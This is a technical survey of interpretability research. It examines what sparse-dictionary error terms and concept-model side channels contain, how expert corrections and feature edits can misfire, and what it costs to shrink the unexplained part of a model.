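Circuit experiments can reveal more about what an error contains by linking it to one task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They trained sparse autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer, and treated every feature and error term as a node. For each node, they estimated how the output would change if the node took its value from a paired sentence, such as one beginning "The teachers" instead of "The teacher".

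They then kept the most important nodes as a circuit and measured its faithfulness:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is how strongly the model's output favors the correct verb. M is the full model, C is a run with every node outside the circuit set to its average value, and ∅ is a run with all nodes set to their average values. A circuit that performs as well as the full model has a faithfulness of 1.

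The error terms made up only 1% to 15% of the variance, but removing the residual-stream errors severely damaged the circuits. Removing the MLP and attention errors did much less harm. Some of this difference comes from where the errors are. As Gurnee points out, replacing the residual stream amounts to replacing everything the model has computed up to that point, while an MLP reconstruction replaces just one contribution to the stream.

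Marks and colleagues also did the reverse, leaving every error in place and disabling features from the circuit. Disabling only a few eliminated the model's performance on the task. So the errors were necessary for good performance, but they didn't contain a second mechanism that could do the task without those features.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) describes a more direct test for information in the error. The test replaces an activation with its average over the task plus the error term, so that only the error still depends on the prompt. In the task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the right name. The model normally prefers the right name by about 3.3 in log-probability. If this preference were 0.3 with the average alone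 and 1.8 with the average plus the error, the error would recover half of what was lost, so it must contain information about the names.

A follow-up project repeated the agreement experiments on a larger model, Gemma-2 2B, with sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". Removing the residual-stream errors again did the most damage. Giving error nodes the values they had in a paired sentence, without changing the features at the same layer, shifted the model towards the other form of the verb. The errors must therefore depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, so they are not just noise.

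The project also found a weakness in the faithfulness score, which the researchers calculated for each sentence and then averaged. When the full model barely prefers either verb, the denominator is close to zero. For example, if m(M) is 0.5, m(∅) is 0.4 and m(C) is 0.9, the score is 5. When they kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the model was confident, the score of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Few sentences scored near 0.53, because the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. Marks and colleagues average m over all sentences before dividing, so this problem should affect their scores less.

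### Spread-out computation or damage from unusual activations

These errors may matter because they hold intermediate computation spread over several layers. A model may build its representation of "the subject is plural" gradually, with each layer adding a piece. The partial result might not match any recognisable property of the text, so a dictionary trained on a single layer would be unlikely to learn a feature for it. Only the finished version would appear as a feature, in a later layer.

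The follow-up project found some support for this. Setting nearly all the residual-stream errors at the last word to their averages reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 important features at each of layers 18 and 19 then raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85, so most of the errors' influence seems to pass through features at those layers. In the circuit, error nodes in earlier layers also connected mainly to one another, as they would if they passed along a partial result, although ordinary missing features would produce the same pattern.

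The other explanation is that removing the errors puts the model into states that didn't occur in training, which damages it whatever the errors contain. The MLPs that normally compute the features at layers 18 and 19 may fail on this unusual input, and restoring those features by hand would repair the result. The restoration experiment can't separate this explanation from the first. The paired-sentence experiment is evidence that damage isn't the full explanation, because unusual activations wouldn't consistently favour one verb. But the same result would be expected if the errors held weakened copies of a "plural subject" feature that the dictionary already has.

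Swapping errors between sentences would separate the explanations better. An experimenter would run the model on "The girls that the assistants hate", replace every residual-stream activation with its reconstruction, and add errors recorded from other sentences. If the errors help only by making the activations resemble those the model normally processes, errors from sentences with singular and plural subjects should restore the right verb equally well. If the errors encode the subject's number, those from plural-subject sentences should help, while those from singular-subject sentences should make the wrong verb more likely. The experimenter could then remove the part of each error that lies along known "plural" features and repeat the test to see how much of the effect comes from known features that the reconstruction weakened.

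A second test would restore the linear and nonlinear errors separately. If restoring the linear part has most of the effect, the likely explanation is missing features or partial results. If only the nonlinear part has an effect, damage from errors introduced by the dictionary itself becomes more plausible. The swap is probably the stronger test, because this one depends on how cleanly the split separates those sources of error. The follow-up project ran neither test.

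To confirm that computation is spread over layers, researchers would need a dictionary that covers several layers at once and leaves less of the effect in the errors. The project tried to train one, but many of its features never became active. A smaller replication also suggests that this kind of dictionary is needed. David Udell applied Marks and colleagues' method to five prompts in GPT-2 small. The most important final feature matched the model's next word on only two, and the features feeding into it mostly had no clear meaning. Udell concluded that explanations built from single-layer dictionaries can't be combined into a full account. Five prompts are not much evidence, and the experiment didn't examine the errors themselves.

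Earlier features don't account for much of the error either, at least in a simple way. For one dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error from reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer. Each reconstruction predicted only 6% to 10% of it. A circuit analyst could use this to trace a small part of what enters an error node.

### What side channels carry

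Side channels are easier to examine in one respect, because the training data include concept labels. An auditor can train a probe to predict each labelled concept from the side channel alone. If the probe succeeds, the side channel contains a copy of the concept or something closely correlated with it. In photographs of faces, for instance, a unit that encodes "male" would also help predict "beard".

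Probing a side channel for one concept at a time can make a combination of concepts look like a noisy copy of each one. In Debot and Marra's exactly-one-of-two task, the side channel has a unit for each of the two ways the answer can be yes. When either unit is active, a probe can recover the values of both concepts. When neither is, the concepts are both true or both false, and the probe can do no better than chance. If all four combinations are equally common, the probe therefore predicts each concept correctly 75% of the time, while a probe for "exactly one holds" would be right every time.

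*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis et al., 2023) benchmarks methods for removing the overlap between the side channel and the concepts, so that the side channel complements the concepts without encoding them again. Later methods have tended to encourage a model to use its concepts more, rather than control what the side channel contains.

Debot and Marra argue that disentanglement is the wrong target for interpretability. A fully disentangled side channel can still determine the answer using information that no concept covers, and a model whose last step ignores the side channel is interpretable whatever that channel contains. Disentanglement can also do harm, for example when the concepts contain everything the task needs and the side channel selects which logic rule to apply. Removing all concept information from the side channel then leaves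 it no basis for the selection, which becomes effectively random.

Rules also show why knowing the source of the content isn't enough. Debot and Marra imagine an input for which all five of a model's concepts are true, and the model's side channel produces the rule "answer yes if all five hold". The rules "answer yes if the first holds" and "always answer yes" would give the same answer for that input. With "always answer yes", the side channel would determine the answer alone, even if it had used only concept information.

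If the last step is linear, its weights at least show which unlabelled units to examine. In Debot and Marra's CelebA model trained only for accuracy, many of the ten largest weights for "young" belonged to unlabelled units. In a similar model trained to depend less on its side channel, the large weights belonged to named attributes such as grey hair, and accuracy was almost the same (84.75%, compared with 84.94%). The named attributes could therefore probably provide much of what the unlabelled units contributed.

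The weights don't show what an unlabelled unit represents. "Male" and "attractive" are good candidates to probe for, because the dataset labels them but the concept list omits them. A unit with a large weight has little effect if its value hardly varies, so multiplying each weight by the typical variation of its unit ranks the units more fairly.

### A protocol for examining the unexplained part

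The same four steps work for side channels and error terms.

1. Probe for known content. Train probes on the unexplained part alone to predict the named concepts, likely missing concepts, simple combinations and the answer. Run the same probes on the full activation for comparison, and tune them carefully. In the Gemma-2 project, probes on the error term at first seemed to beat probes on the full activation, but the advantage disappeared with a better fitting method. A successful probe shows only that information is present. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that even a suitable one-layer network with random weights makes "both are true" readable for every pair of features, whether or not anything uses it.

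2. Patch in values from paired inputs. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, swap only their unexplained parts, and record which way the answer moves. Then set the explained part to its average and check whether the unexplained part alone still favours the right answer.

3. Compare with random vectors of equal norm. Build them from differences between other activations, because completely random directions make almost any error look important. For a side channel, use values from unrelated inputs. If the paired swap has no more effect than these, the result is evidence of damage rather than content.

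4. Look for clusters. Collect the inputs on which removing the unexplained part changes the answer, group their unexplained vectors by similarity, and write a description of what each group has in common. For an error term, a second dictionary trained on the errors can do the grouping. Then repeat the process on random directions, since people and language models can find a plausible theme in almost anything. Shi and colleagues cite work in which random directions produced coherent-looking examples about as often as trained neurons did. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, dictionaries for untrained models got automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained ones. A description should count as a finding only if it predicts which new inputs belong to the group, and if changing the unexplained part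 along the group's shared direction moves the answer as the description implies.

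## Checking that edits to the explained part do what the explanation predicts

An explanation of a network implies predictions about how edits will change the network's behavior. If a concept model grades arthritis partly from the concept "bone spur", correcting the predicted value of that concept should move the grade in the direction a radiologist expects. If an attribution graph shows a feature for Texas promoting a feature for saying "Austin", suppressing the Texas feature should weaken the "Austin" feature.

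Both edits leave the unexplained part at its old value. When the radiologist overwrites "bone spur", the side channel still holds whatever the model computed from the x-ray, possibly including the same mistake. When an analyst suppresses the Texas feature, the error terms still come from a prompt about Dallas. The rest of the network then receives values that may contradict each other and may never have occurred together in training. Reliance scores such as SIS can't detect this, because computing them changes the side channel and leaves the concepts alone.

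### Updating the side channel after a correction

Marcou and colleagues designed their model, Res-SCBM, to update the side channel whenever someone corrects a concept. For each image, the network predicts a raw score for every concept and every unlabelled unit, along with how much these scores vary together. It treats the scores as draws from one multivariate Gaussian, which is a bell curve extended to many variables. When an expert sets the concept scores to s, the expected scores of the unlabelled units change by the standard rule for such a distribution:

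μ_r(new) = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (s − μ_c).

Here μ_c and μ_r are the original expected scores of the concepts and the unlabelled units, Σ_cc describes how the concepts vary together, and Σ_rc describes how the units vary with the concepts.

Suppose a model has one concept, "webbed feet", with a score of −1 and a variance of 2, and one unlabelled unit with a score of 0. Their covariance is 1. If an expert corrects the concept's score to 3, the unit's score rises by ½ × 4 = 2, which raises its probability of being active from 50% to 88%. If the covariance were zero, the unit's score would stay at 0.

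On the bird photographs with 22 attributes, Res-SCBM scored 68.2% before any corrections, against 47.9% for a strict model. Nearly all of this advantage came from the unlabelled units, since a model with the joint Gaussian but no side channel reached only 49.0%. Res-SCBM also beat a concept embedding model when the expert corrected only a few attributes, but it was already 3.4 points ahead before any corrections.

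With 500 unlabelled units, Res-SCBM responded well to corrections only when its training included L_int, a loss that penalises wrong answers after every concept is set to its true value. The versions with and without this loss update the side channel by the same rule, so the update alone does not keep corrections useful.

It's unclear how much the update contributes. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary concept residual model with 500 unlabelled units and a similar loss, and it responded strongly to corrections even though its side channel never changed. Marcou and colleagues also point out that their method is limited because the update uses only the covariance the model predicts for a single image. That covariance can be almost zero for every image even when a concept and an unlabelled unit rise and fall together across a dataset because both depend on the image.

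On the animal photographs, Res-SCBM's concept predictions got slightly worse after the first few corrections before they recovered, so some corrections must have pushed other concepts in the wrong direction.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga gives two criteria for the leakage he considers benign. For a model with concept predictions Ĉ and a separate side channel Z, they are

sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

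localization: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ).

Sufficiency means the side channel supplies everything the input reveals about the answer beyond what the true concepts reveal. Localization means each concept's slot contributes as much information as the true concept would, given all the others (the subscript −i means every concept except i). If the side channel duplicated a concept's information, the concept's slot would add too little, and correcting the slot might change nothing.

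He can't optimise localization directly, but he shows that minimising L_int achieves sufficiency under standard assumptions. He suggests that localization follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions. Once training supplies a concept's true value in a fixed slot, reading it there is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

His 500-unit model supports this. It predicted the named concepts about as well as a strict model did, and it classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the strict model. He also compared the two models' five largest last-layer weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, nearly as many as between two training runs of the strict model (4.5). Without L_int, only 2.0 matched.

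The matching weights show that the two models use the named concepts in similar ways, but not that those concepts explain the leaky model's answers. Its extra 26 points of accuracy must come largely from the unlabelled units, and hundreds of small weights can have a large combined effect even if none is in the top five.

### A model that gets worse when its concept is corrected

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that meeting the two criteria does not make corrections safe. They prove this by constructing a tiny model, which is easier to follow as an invented dosing problem.

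Suppose the right dose of a drug is 1 mg if a patient has condition C, plus 10 mg if the patient has condition U. Each condition affects half of all patients, independently of the other. C is the model's only named concept, and the model gets it wrong for 1% of patients. Nobody labelled U, so the side channel has to supply it. It does so indirectly, through a value Z that is 1 if U differs from the model's prediction of C and 0 otherwise. The last step recovers U from Z and the predicted C, then adds up the dose.

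This works even when the model is wrong about C, because Z was computed from the same wrong value. The errors cancel when the last step recovers U, and the dose is off by only 1 mg. If a doctor corrects C while Z stays fixed, the last step compares Z with a value that Z was not computed from, and gets U wrong. The table covers the patients for whom the model had C wrong; a correction changes nothing for the others.

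| True C | True U | Predicted C | Z | Right dose | Dose before correction | Dose after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Every error grows from 1 mg to 10 mg. The average squared error over all patients rises from 0.01 to 1. In general, if U is worth b mg and the model gets C wrong with probability p, the correction adds (b² − 1)p to the average squared error.

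The model meets the localization criterion exactly, because the predicted C adds one bit of information about the dose once Z is known, just as the true C does on its own. It nearly meets the sufficiency criterion, because knowing C leaves one bit about the dose unknown and Z supplies 0.92 of it. If U were worth 100 mg instead of 10, the squared error after correction would rise to 100, but both information measures would stay the same. They depend on how distinguishable the four doses are, not on how far apart they are. Making p small enough and b large enough brings sufficiency arbitrarily close to exact while making the harm arbitrarily large.

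The construction is limited as evidence against leaky models. The correction replaces a less serious mistake with a more serious one, but the model gives exactly the right dose to 99% of patients both before and after it. A classifier scored only on right and wrong answers would therefore score no worse after the correction.

Espinosa Zarlenga had also written that no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee useful corrections, because corrections also depend on the last step. That is correct, but a better last step would not fix this model. If the last step were retrained for corrected inputs, with Z unchanged, the average squared error would still be 0.99. The side channel, Z, has to change. If Z stored U, correcting C would always produce the right dose, and using L_int to train the side channel and the last step together would favour that solution. The proof is therefore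 a stronger objection to using the criteria to approve a finished model than to training with L_int.

The example is also difficult for an automatic update like Res-SCBM's. Across all patients, the predicted C and Z are uncorrelated, so an update based on the overall covariance would not change Z. Res-SCBM predicts a separate covariance for each input, so in principle it could learn to move Z in the same direction as C for patients without U and in the opposite direction for patients with U.

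### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int trains the model for the case in which an expert has corrected every concept, but with dozens of concepts, an expert will usually check a few and stop. Verghese and colleagues tested the effect of partial correction on the bird photographs, using 80 sets of 50 attributes. They trained concept residual models on each set and corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. An order counted as harmful if the average loss rose above its starting level at any point before the last correction.

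With L_int, correcting all 50 attributes slightly lowered the loss on average, whereas without it the same corrections raised the loss. But 91.2% of the paths still passed through a harmful state. Adding a second loss that penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse reduced this share to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

The 91.2% is less serious than it sounds, because the average rises in loss were small. The largest rise in loss for the models trained with L_int averaged 0.0054, compared with a rise of 0.0198 after all corrections in models trained without it. The second loss reduced the 0.0054 to 0.0004. However, these are averages over a test set, so a correction could still do serious damage in a few cases.

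Correcting concepts did harm more often when the attribute list left out more of what the task needed. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the last step then learns to rely on particular combinations of concept predictions and side-channel values, including the model's usual mistakes. Correcting a concept breaks the combination. The same can happen without a side channel if someone corrects "black wings" but not the closely related "dark upperparts".

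### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Expert corrections are most useful when a model is given an image unlike its training data, such as a noisy scan that a person can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that a side channel can also do the most damage on such images. They added speckled noise to photographs and then corrected the concepts. In a strict model, each correction replaces a value with a constant, so after enough corrections the noise makes no difference. In a concept embedding model, each correction chooses between two vectors that the model computed from the noisy image. Even with every concept corrected, the last layer still received unfamiliar vectors, and accuracy was much lower than on clean images, an effect they call leakage poisoning.

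Bounded intervenability is a proposed minimum standard for corrections. After an expert corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only those corrected values, because otherwise ignoring the image would give more accurate predictions.

Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept a general vector, which is the same for every image, and adds an image-specific vector whose influence depends on the model's confidence:

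vector used = general vector + (1 − H) × image-specific vector.

H is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted concept probability. At a probability of 99%, H is 0.08 and the image-specific vector keeps 92% of its strength. At 50%, H is 1 and the vector disappears. Concept predictions tended to be less certain on noisy images, so the formula removes more of the side channel for those images.

On noisy images, MixCEM usually met the minimum standard, but fell short on one dataset and briefly on another. On the animal images with nine attributes, it was up to about 48% more accurate than concept embeddings after corrections. It doesn't always recover the accuracy it has on clean images, and experts can't correct a concept they can't identify in the image. The gate also depends on the model being uncertain when it should be, so a model that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image would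 keep most of the misleading vector.

### Perturbing features in the original model

Researchers who use sparse dictionaries want each feature to respond to a single concept, and Espinosa Zarlenga regards localization as a formal version of that aim. Editing one feature to steer a language model, which some developers propose as a safety fix, then works only if the rest of the activation doesn't undo or distort the edit.

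Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by editing features in the original model. They usually set a group of related features to the opposite of its normal value, held the attention patterns fixed, and recorded the effects on later features and on the output. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it were adding two numbers ending in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the rough size of the sum, but it didn't predict the exact answer.

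For a broader test, they suppressed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one feature at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. The graphs were therefore fairly good at identifying the links that matter most. The comparison ranked absolute values, so it didn't test whether the graphs correctly predicted the direction or size of each change.

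Part of this agreement comes from the set-up. If feature A directly excites feature B and attention is frozen, the link between them is a fixed weight, so suppressing A weakens B almost by definition. It is more informative to check whether the effect continues from B to C and on to the output. The case studies were also more likely to show agreement because the researchers typically tried the edit over several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

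A stricter test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change at one token in both models and compared how the residual stream changed at each later layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares only direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. If two changes have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, their normalized squared error is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The reported error matches this only roughly, because the reported figures are averages, but the match suggests that after one layer the local replacement model gets the size of an effect about right and its direction partly wrong.

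The discrepancies compound in later layers. The predicted direction gets gradually worse, and the predicted size can become wildly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. A larger dictionary can therefore improve reconstruction while making predictions about edits worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. The original model rescales its vectors at every layer, so it shrinks an edit that makes a vector longer, but the local replacement model keeps using the old scale.

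This test kept attention frozen in the original model as well. In normal use, an edit can also change which tokens the model attends to, so agreement would probably be lower.

### What freezing the error terms assumes

The local replacement model also keeps its error terms fixed, although they are specific to one input, as Hanna and Ameisen note. To see what this assumes about an edit, write an MLP's true output as t(x) + e(x), where x is its input, t is the transcoder's reconstruction and e is the error. Suppose an edit in an earlier layer changes the input from x to x′. Then:

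original model: t(x′) + e(x′)

local replacement model: t(x′) + e(x).

The two differ by e(x′) − e(x). Freezing the error treats this difference as zero, as if nothing the dictionary missed responds to the edit. That is usually close to true for very small edits, but it becomes less plausible as edits grow, and Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output. Any difference at one layer also changes the input to the next, which is one way discrepancies can compound.

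The assumption may not hold in general. Engels and colleagues predicted much of the error in sparse autoencoders with a linear function of the activation, so the error should change when the activation does. Transcoder errors should behave in much the same way, although that study did not test them.

A related problem affects edits even in the original model. At the edited layer, the edit changes only the feature's own contribution and leaves the error as it was. Take again a feature with a true strength of 10 and an estimate of 8, and suppose it stands for "plural subject". Setting the feature to zero leaves 2 units of "plural" in place, so the analyst may conclude that the feature matters less than it does. Setting it to −8 leaves −6, which gives the model evidence against a plural subject. A large change in the output then shows that the model responds to the direction, but not what it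 would do if the concept were absent.

### Checks before trusting an edit

Before running the edit, the analyst should write down which outputs should change according to the explanation, in which direction and by roughly how much, and which outputs should stay the same. For a language model, the prediction should also specify the layers to edit and the strength of the edit. If the analyst needs to search for a strength that works, they should use different prompts for the search and the test.

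*DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to an image generator, points out that an edit inside the local replacement model agrees with the graph by definition, so the test has to run in the original model. The error terms, normalization and attention after the edit should all be free to change. Repeating the edit with attention frozen shows how much of the effect passes through changes in attention. Effects at least two steps from the edited feature should count most, since direct effects are nearly guaranteed.

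To test whether the unexplained part contradicts the edit, the analyst can replace that part with one taken from an input that matches the edit. For a concept model, the analyst finds a similar image in which the corrected value is true, then runs the model with the corrected concept and that image's side channel. If the answer differs from the one with the old side channel, the old values may be offsetting the correction. The same test works for a language model, using error terms from a paired prompt. Other differences between the two inputs can also change the answer, so the analyst should look for a consistent pattern across many pairs.

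Tests of concept models should use the corrections that experts will actually make, usually to one to five concepts, in the order people check them. The results should include the cases that got worse as well as the average. Bounded intervenability is a useful minimum. The tests should also include blurred, noisy or otherwise unusual inputs, because good results on clean images are weak evidence of how a model will handle these.

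Comparison with random vectors of equal norm is as useful for edits as for error terms. The range of edits tested also limits the conclusion. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the rule for choosing edits as part of the claim. Swapping each internal value with 10% probability tests a much weaker claim than swapping each with 50% probability, and an explanation can pass the first test and fail the second. A report that an edit "works" should therefore state the strengths, layers, combinations and kinds of input tested.

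## What it costs to shrink the unexplained part

The effects of edits are easier to predict when the unexplained part has little influence, so designers have good reason to shrink it. Doing so can reduce accuracy, require more computing power, or mean giving up a last step that people can read. Training can also lower the measured unexplained share by moving content to another part of the explanation, where nobody understands it any better.

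### Penalising disagreement between the two modes

The most direct method for a concept model is to train it to give the same answers with and without its side channel. Debot and Marra do this by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = answer loss + α · concept loss + β · D(p, p₀).

Here p is the full model's distribution over answers, p₀ is its distribution in explained-only mode, and D measures how far apart they are, for example with symmetric KL divergence. The weights α and β set how much correct concepts and agreement matter relative to correct answers. SIS would make a poor penalty because the number of changed answers usually stays the same when training adjusts the network slightly. D changes with these small adjustments and also reflects changes in confidence, which SIS does not measure.

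The linear model whose large weights for "young" belonged to named attributes was trained with this penalty on the CelebA photographs, and it was only 0.19 points less accurate than its unpenalised counterpart. Debot and Marra picked the most accurate model of each kind, so this gap is at the low end of the trade-off, and greater independence can reduce accuracy further.

The penalty reduces accuracy very little when the concepts contain everything the task needs and the last network is flexible. On MNIST-Addition, penalised concept residual models and concept embedding models reached high accuracy while barely using their side channels.

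### When a simple last step needs the side channel

Many designers prefer a linear last step because its weights show how much each concept counts. But without the side channel, a linear step can't solve Debot and Marra's exclusive-or (XOR) task, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts holds. One unlabelled side-channel unit, z, is enough if it is active only when both concepts hold. The output is then yes when c₁ + c₂ − 2z is above ½.

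| c₁ | c₂ | Right answer | z | c₁ + c₂ − 2z | Same sum with z fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With z fixed at 0, only the last answer changes. If the four cases are equally common, SIS is 0.75. No linear model that gets every case right can have a higher SIS, because a linear formula on these two concepts alone gets at most three cases right. A strong enough penalty would raise SIS to 1 but lower accuracy to 75%. A small neural network could reach an SIS of 1 and 100% accuracy, but its weights would not show how it combines the concepts.

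Debot and Marra therefore separate two kinds of interpretability. A model has functional interpretability if people can follow its last step, and representation interpretability if that step uses only labelled inputs. The XOR example shows that improving one can harm the other.

A richer last step can sometimes provide both. For XOR, a designer could add the product c₁ · c₂, which means "both hold", as a third input, and a linear step could then do without z. This gets unwieldy with long concept lists. The 112 bird attributes, for example, form 6,216 pairs. Logic rules are another option. On MNIST-Addition, the concept memory reasoner at first failed to learn rules that worked without its side channel. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from decision trees, it became nearly perfect on both accuracy and SIS. But the rules make the explanation longer. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so a full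 set of rules for that sum alone has to cover ten cases.

### Switching the side channel off at random

Side-channel dropout switches off the whole side channel with probability p during training. On average, training then minimises

(1 − p) · (loss with z) + p · (loss without z).

Kalampalikis and colleagues tested this in CREAM, a concept model whose designer specifies which concepts may influence which answers. They measured the model's reliance on the concepts with a score called Concept Channel Importance, which they recommend keeping above 0.5. Higher dropout rates raised the score, and models with complete concept lists needed less dropout.

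They also removed groups of concepts from the bird data. With p = 0.1, the concepts' importance fell below the threshold once about 40% of them were gone, but with p = 0.8 it stayed above the threshold even when only about 10% were left. Accuracy barely changed until more than half the concepts were gone, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the model was relying more on the side channel.

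More dropout slightly lowered accuracy when the concept lists were complete. With incomplete lists, CREAM matched the accuracy of an unconstrained network even when the dropout rate p was close to 1, so heavy dropout doesn't stop a model from relying on its side channel.

One of their datasets has small pictures of clothes in ten classes and an incomplete list of eight concepts, such as "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. A classifier given the true concepts gets 60% right, while CREAM scored 92.4% with its side channel and 57.1% when trained without one. If CREAM's concepts alone can't beat 60%, removing the side channel must change at least 32% of its answers, so its SIS is at most 0.68, even though Kalampalikis and colleagues chose a dropout rate high enough to meet their threshold.

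Dropout trains the model to do as well as it can without the side channel, but it doesn't penalise the model for giving different answers with and without the channel. This is probably why dropout raised SIS less than the disagreement penalty did in Debot and Marra's comparison on CelebA. They also tried training the concepts to predict the answer on their own and adding a side channel for the rest, but this raised SIS only slightly.

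### Larger dictionaries and cross-layer designs

The simplest way to shrink a dictionary's error term is to add features, but the returns diminish quickly. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 36 layers. Doubling the number of features lowered the FVU by about 11%, and doubling the number active on each token lowered it by about 9%.

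The main transcoder had 32,768 features per layer, with 360 active per token, and left 27% of the variance unexplained. If these trends continued, halving that fraction would take about 76 times as many features or about 200 times as many active features per token. The trends may well not continue, because each covers only a fourfold range and part of the error in sparse autoencoders hardly shrinks as dictionaries grow.

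Cross-layer transcoders are also large because each feature can write to every later layer. A 36-layer model needs 666 decoder matrices, which in this transcoder hold about 89 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model it explains. Smaller models are more manageable. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-parameter model in 17 hours on eight GPUs.

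Distributing the active features better has a much smaller downside than adding more. Zhuo and colleagues compared a transcoder that activates ten features in every layer with one that activates the 360 strongest across all layers. The second had a lower FVU (27.1% versus 27.6%) and a higher average replacement score (0.617 versus 0.577). But its reconstruction was worse in the last nine layers, which matters to an analyst studying those layers.

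Cross-layer features can also reduce error by skipping steps of the computation. Suppose one layer of a network computes whether exactly one of a and b is true, and whether exactly one of c and d is true. The next layer outputs true if both conditions hold. Only four of the 16 inputs produce a true output, so a cross-layer transcoder could give each of the four its own first-layer feature that writes the final output directly. The error would be zero, but the graph would omit the second step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a small Boolean network whose mechanism is known.

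The incentive arises because an active feature can write to more layers with little added penalty. The transcoder for Qwen fits this account, with 13.8 active features per token in layer 3 and 0.9 in the last layer. This doesn't prove that the transcoder skips steps, since some features may really persist from layer to layer. In a preliminary test of two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled the original neurons.

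### Training dictionaries on the model's output

Reconstruction error imperfectly measures how well a dictionary preserves a model's behaviour, so some researchers train dictionaries to match the model's output instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained transcoders to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and its predictions when transcoders replaced all its MLPs.

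In one version, each transcoder read the original model's activations. In the other, it read activations that contained errors from earlier transcoders, as in explained-only mode. The table shows how much the prediction loss rose for per-layer transcoders.

| Training | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| On original activations | As little as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
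| On activations with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | As little as 0.32 |

A transcoder that closely copied each MLP would perform about equally well in both tests. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors had learned to compensate for one another's errors. The agreement rate is therefore weaker evidence about a circuit, because a dictionary trained in explained-only mode can have a high agreement rate without describing the original MLPs. Testing the dictionary on the original activations as well would expose this problem.

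Output training also made the features harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The model did worse on features from output-trained transcoders than on those from reconstruction-trained ones.

Output-trained features also varied more between training runs. For per-layer transcoders, the average similarity between each feature and its closest match in another run was 0.44 with output training and 0.81 with reconstruction training. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this, since a network may have several equally good decompositions.

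Their own alternative, which splits the network's weight matrices into simple pieces, raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test. It was more consistent than the output-trained transcoders, but the best of those did better in the conditions they were trained for.

Combining several objectives may reduce this compensation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains on both the output and the hidden states. It also runs one model up to a given layer and the other from there on, in both orders, and penalises any change in the output. Each replaced layer must then produce activations that the original network can use. These runs still cover few of the about 69 billion ways to combine original and replaced layers in a 36-layer model.

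Draye and colleagues found that training directly for the replacement score was unstable. Even if it worked, it would be risky, because the score doesn't account for signs. Training could raise the score by adding pairs of strong features that cancel each other out, without changing the output.

### Where the content can go instead

In concept models, information from the side channel can leak into the named concepts. On the clothing data with eight concepts, an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 91.0% with a side channel and 91.2% without one. Removing the side channel reduced the official unexplained part to zero without lowering accuracy. But the true concepts allow only 60% accuracy, so the concept values must have carried the missing information. Accuracy fell to about 60% as Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected more of the concepts.

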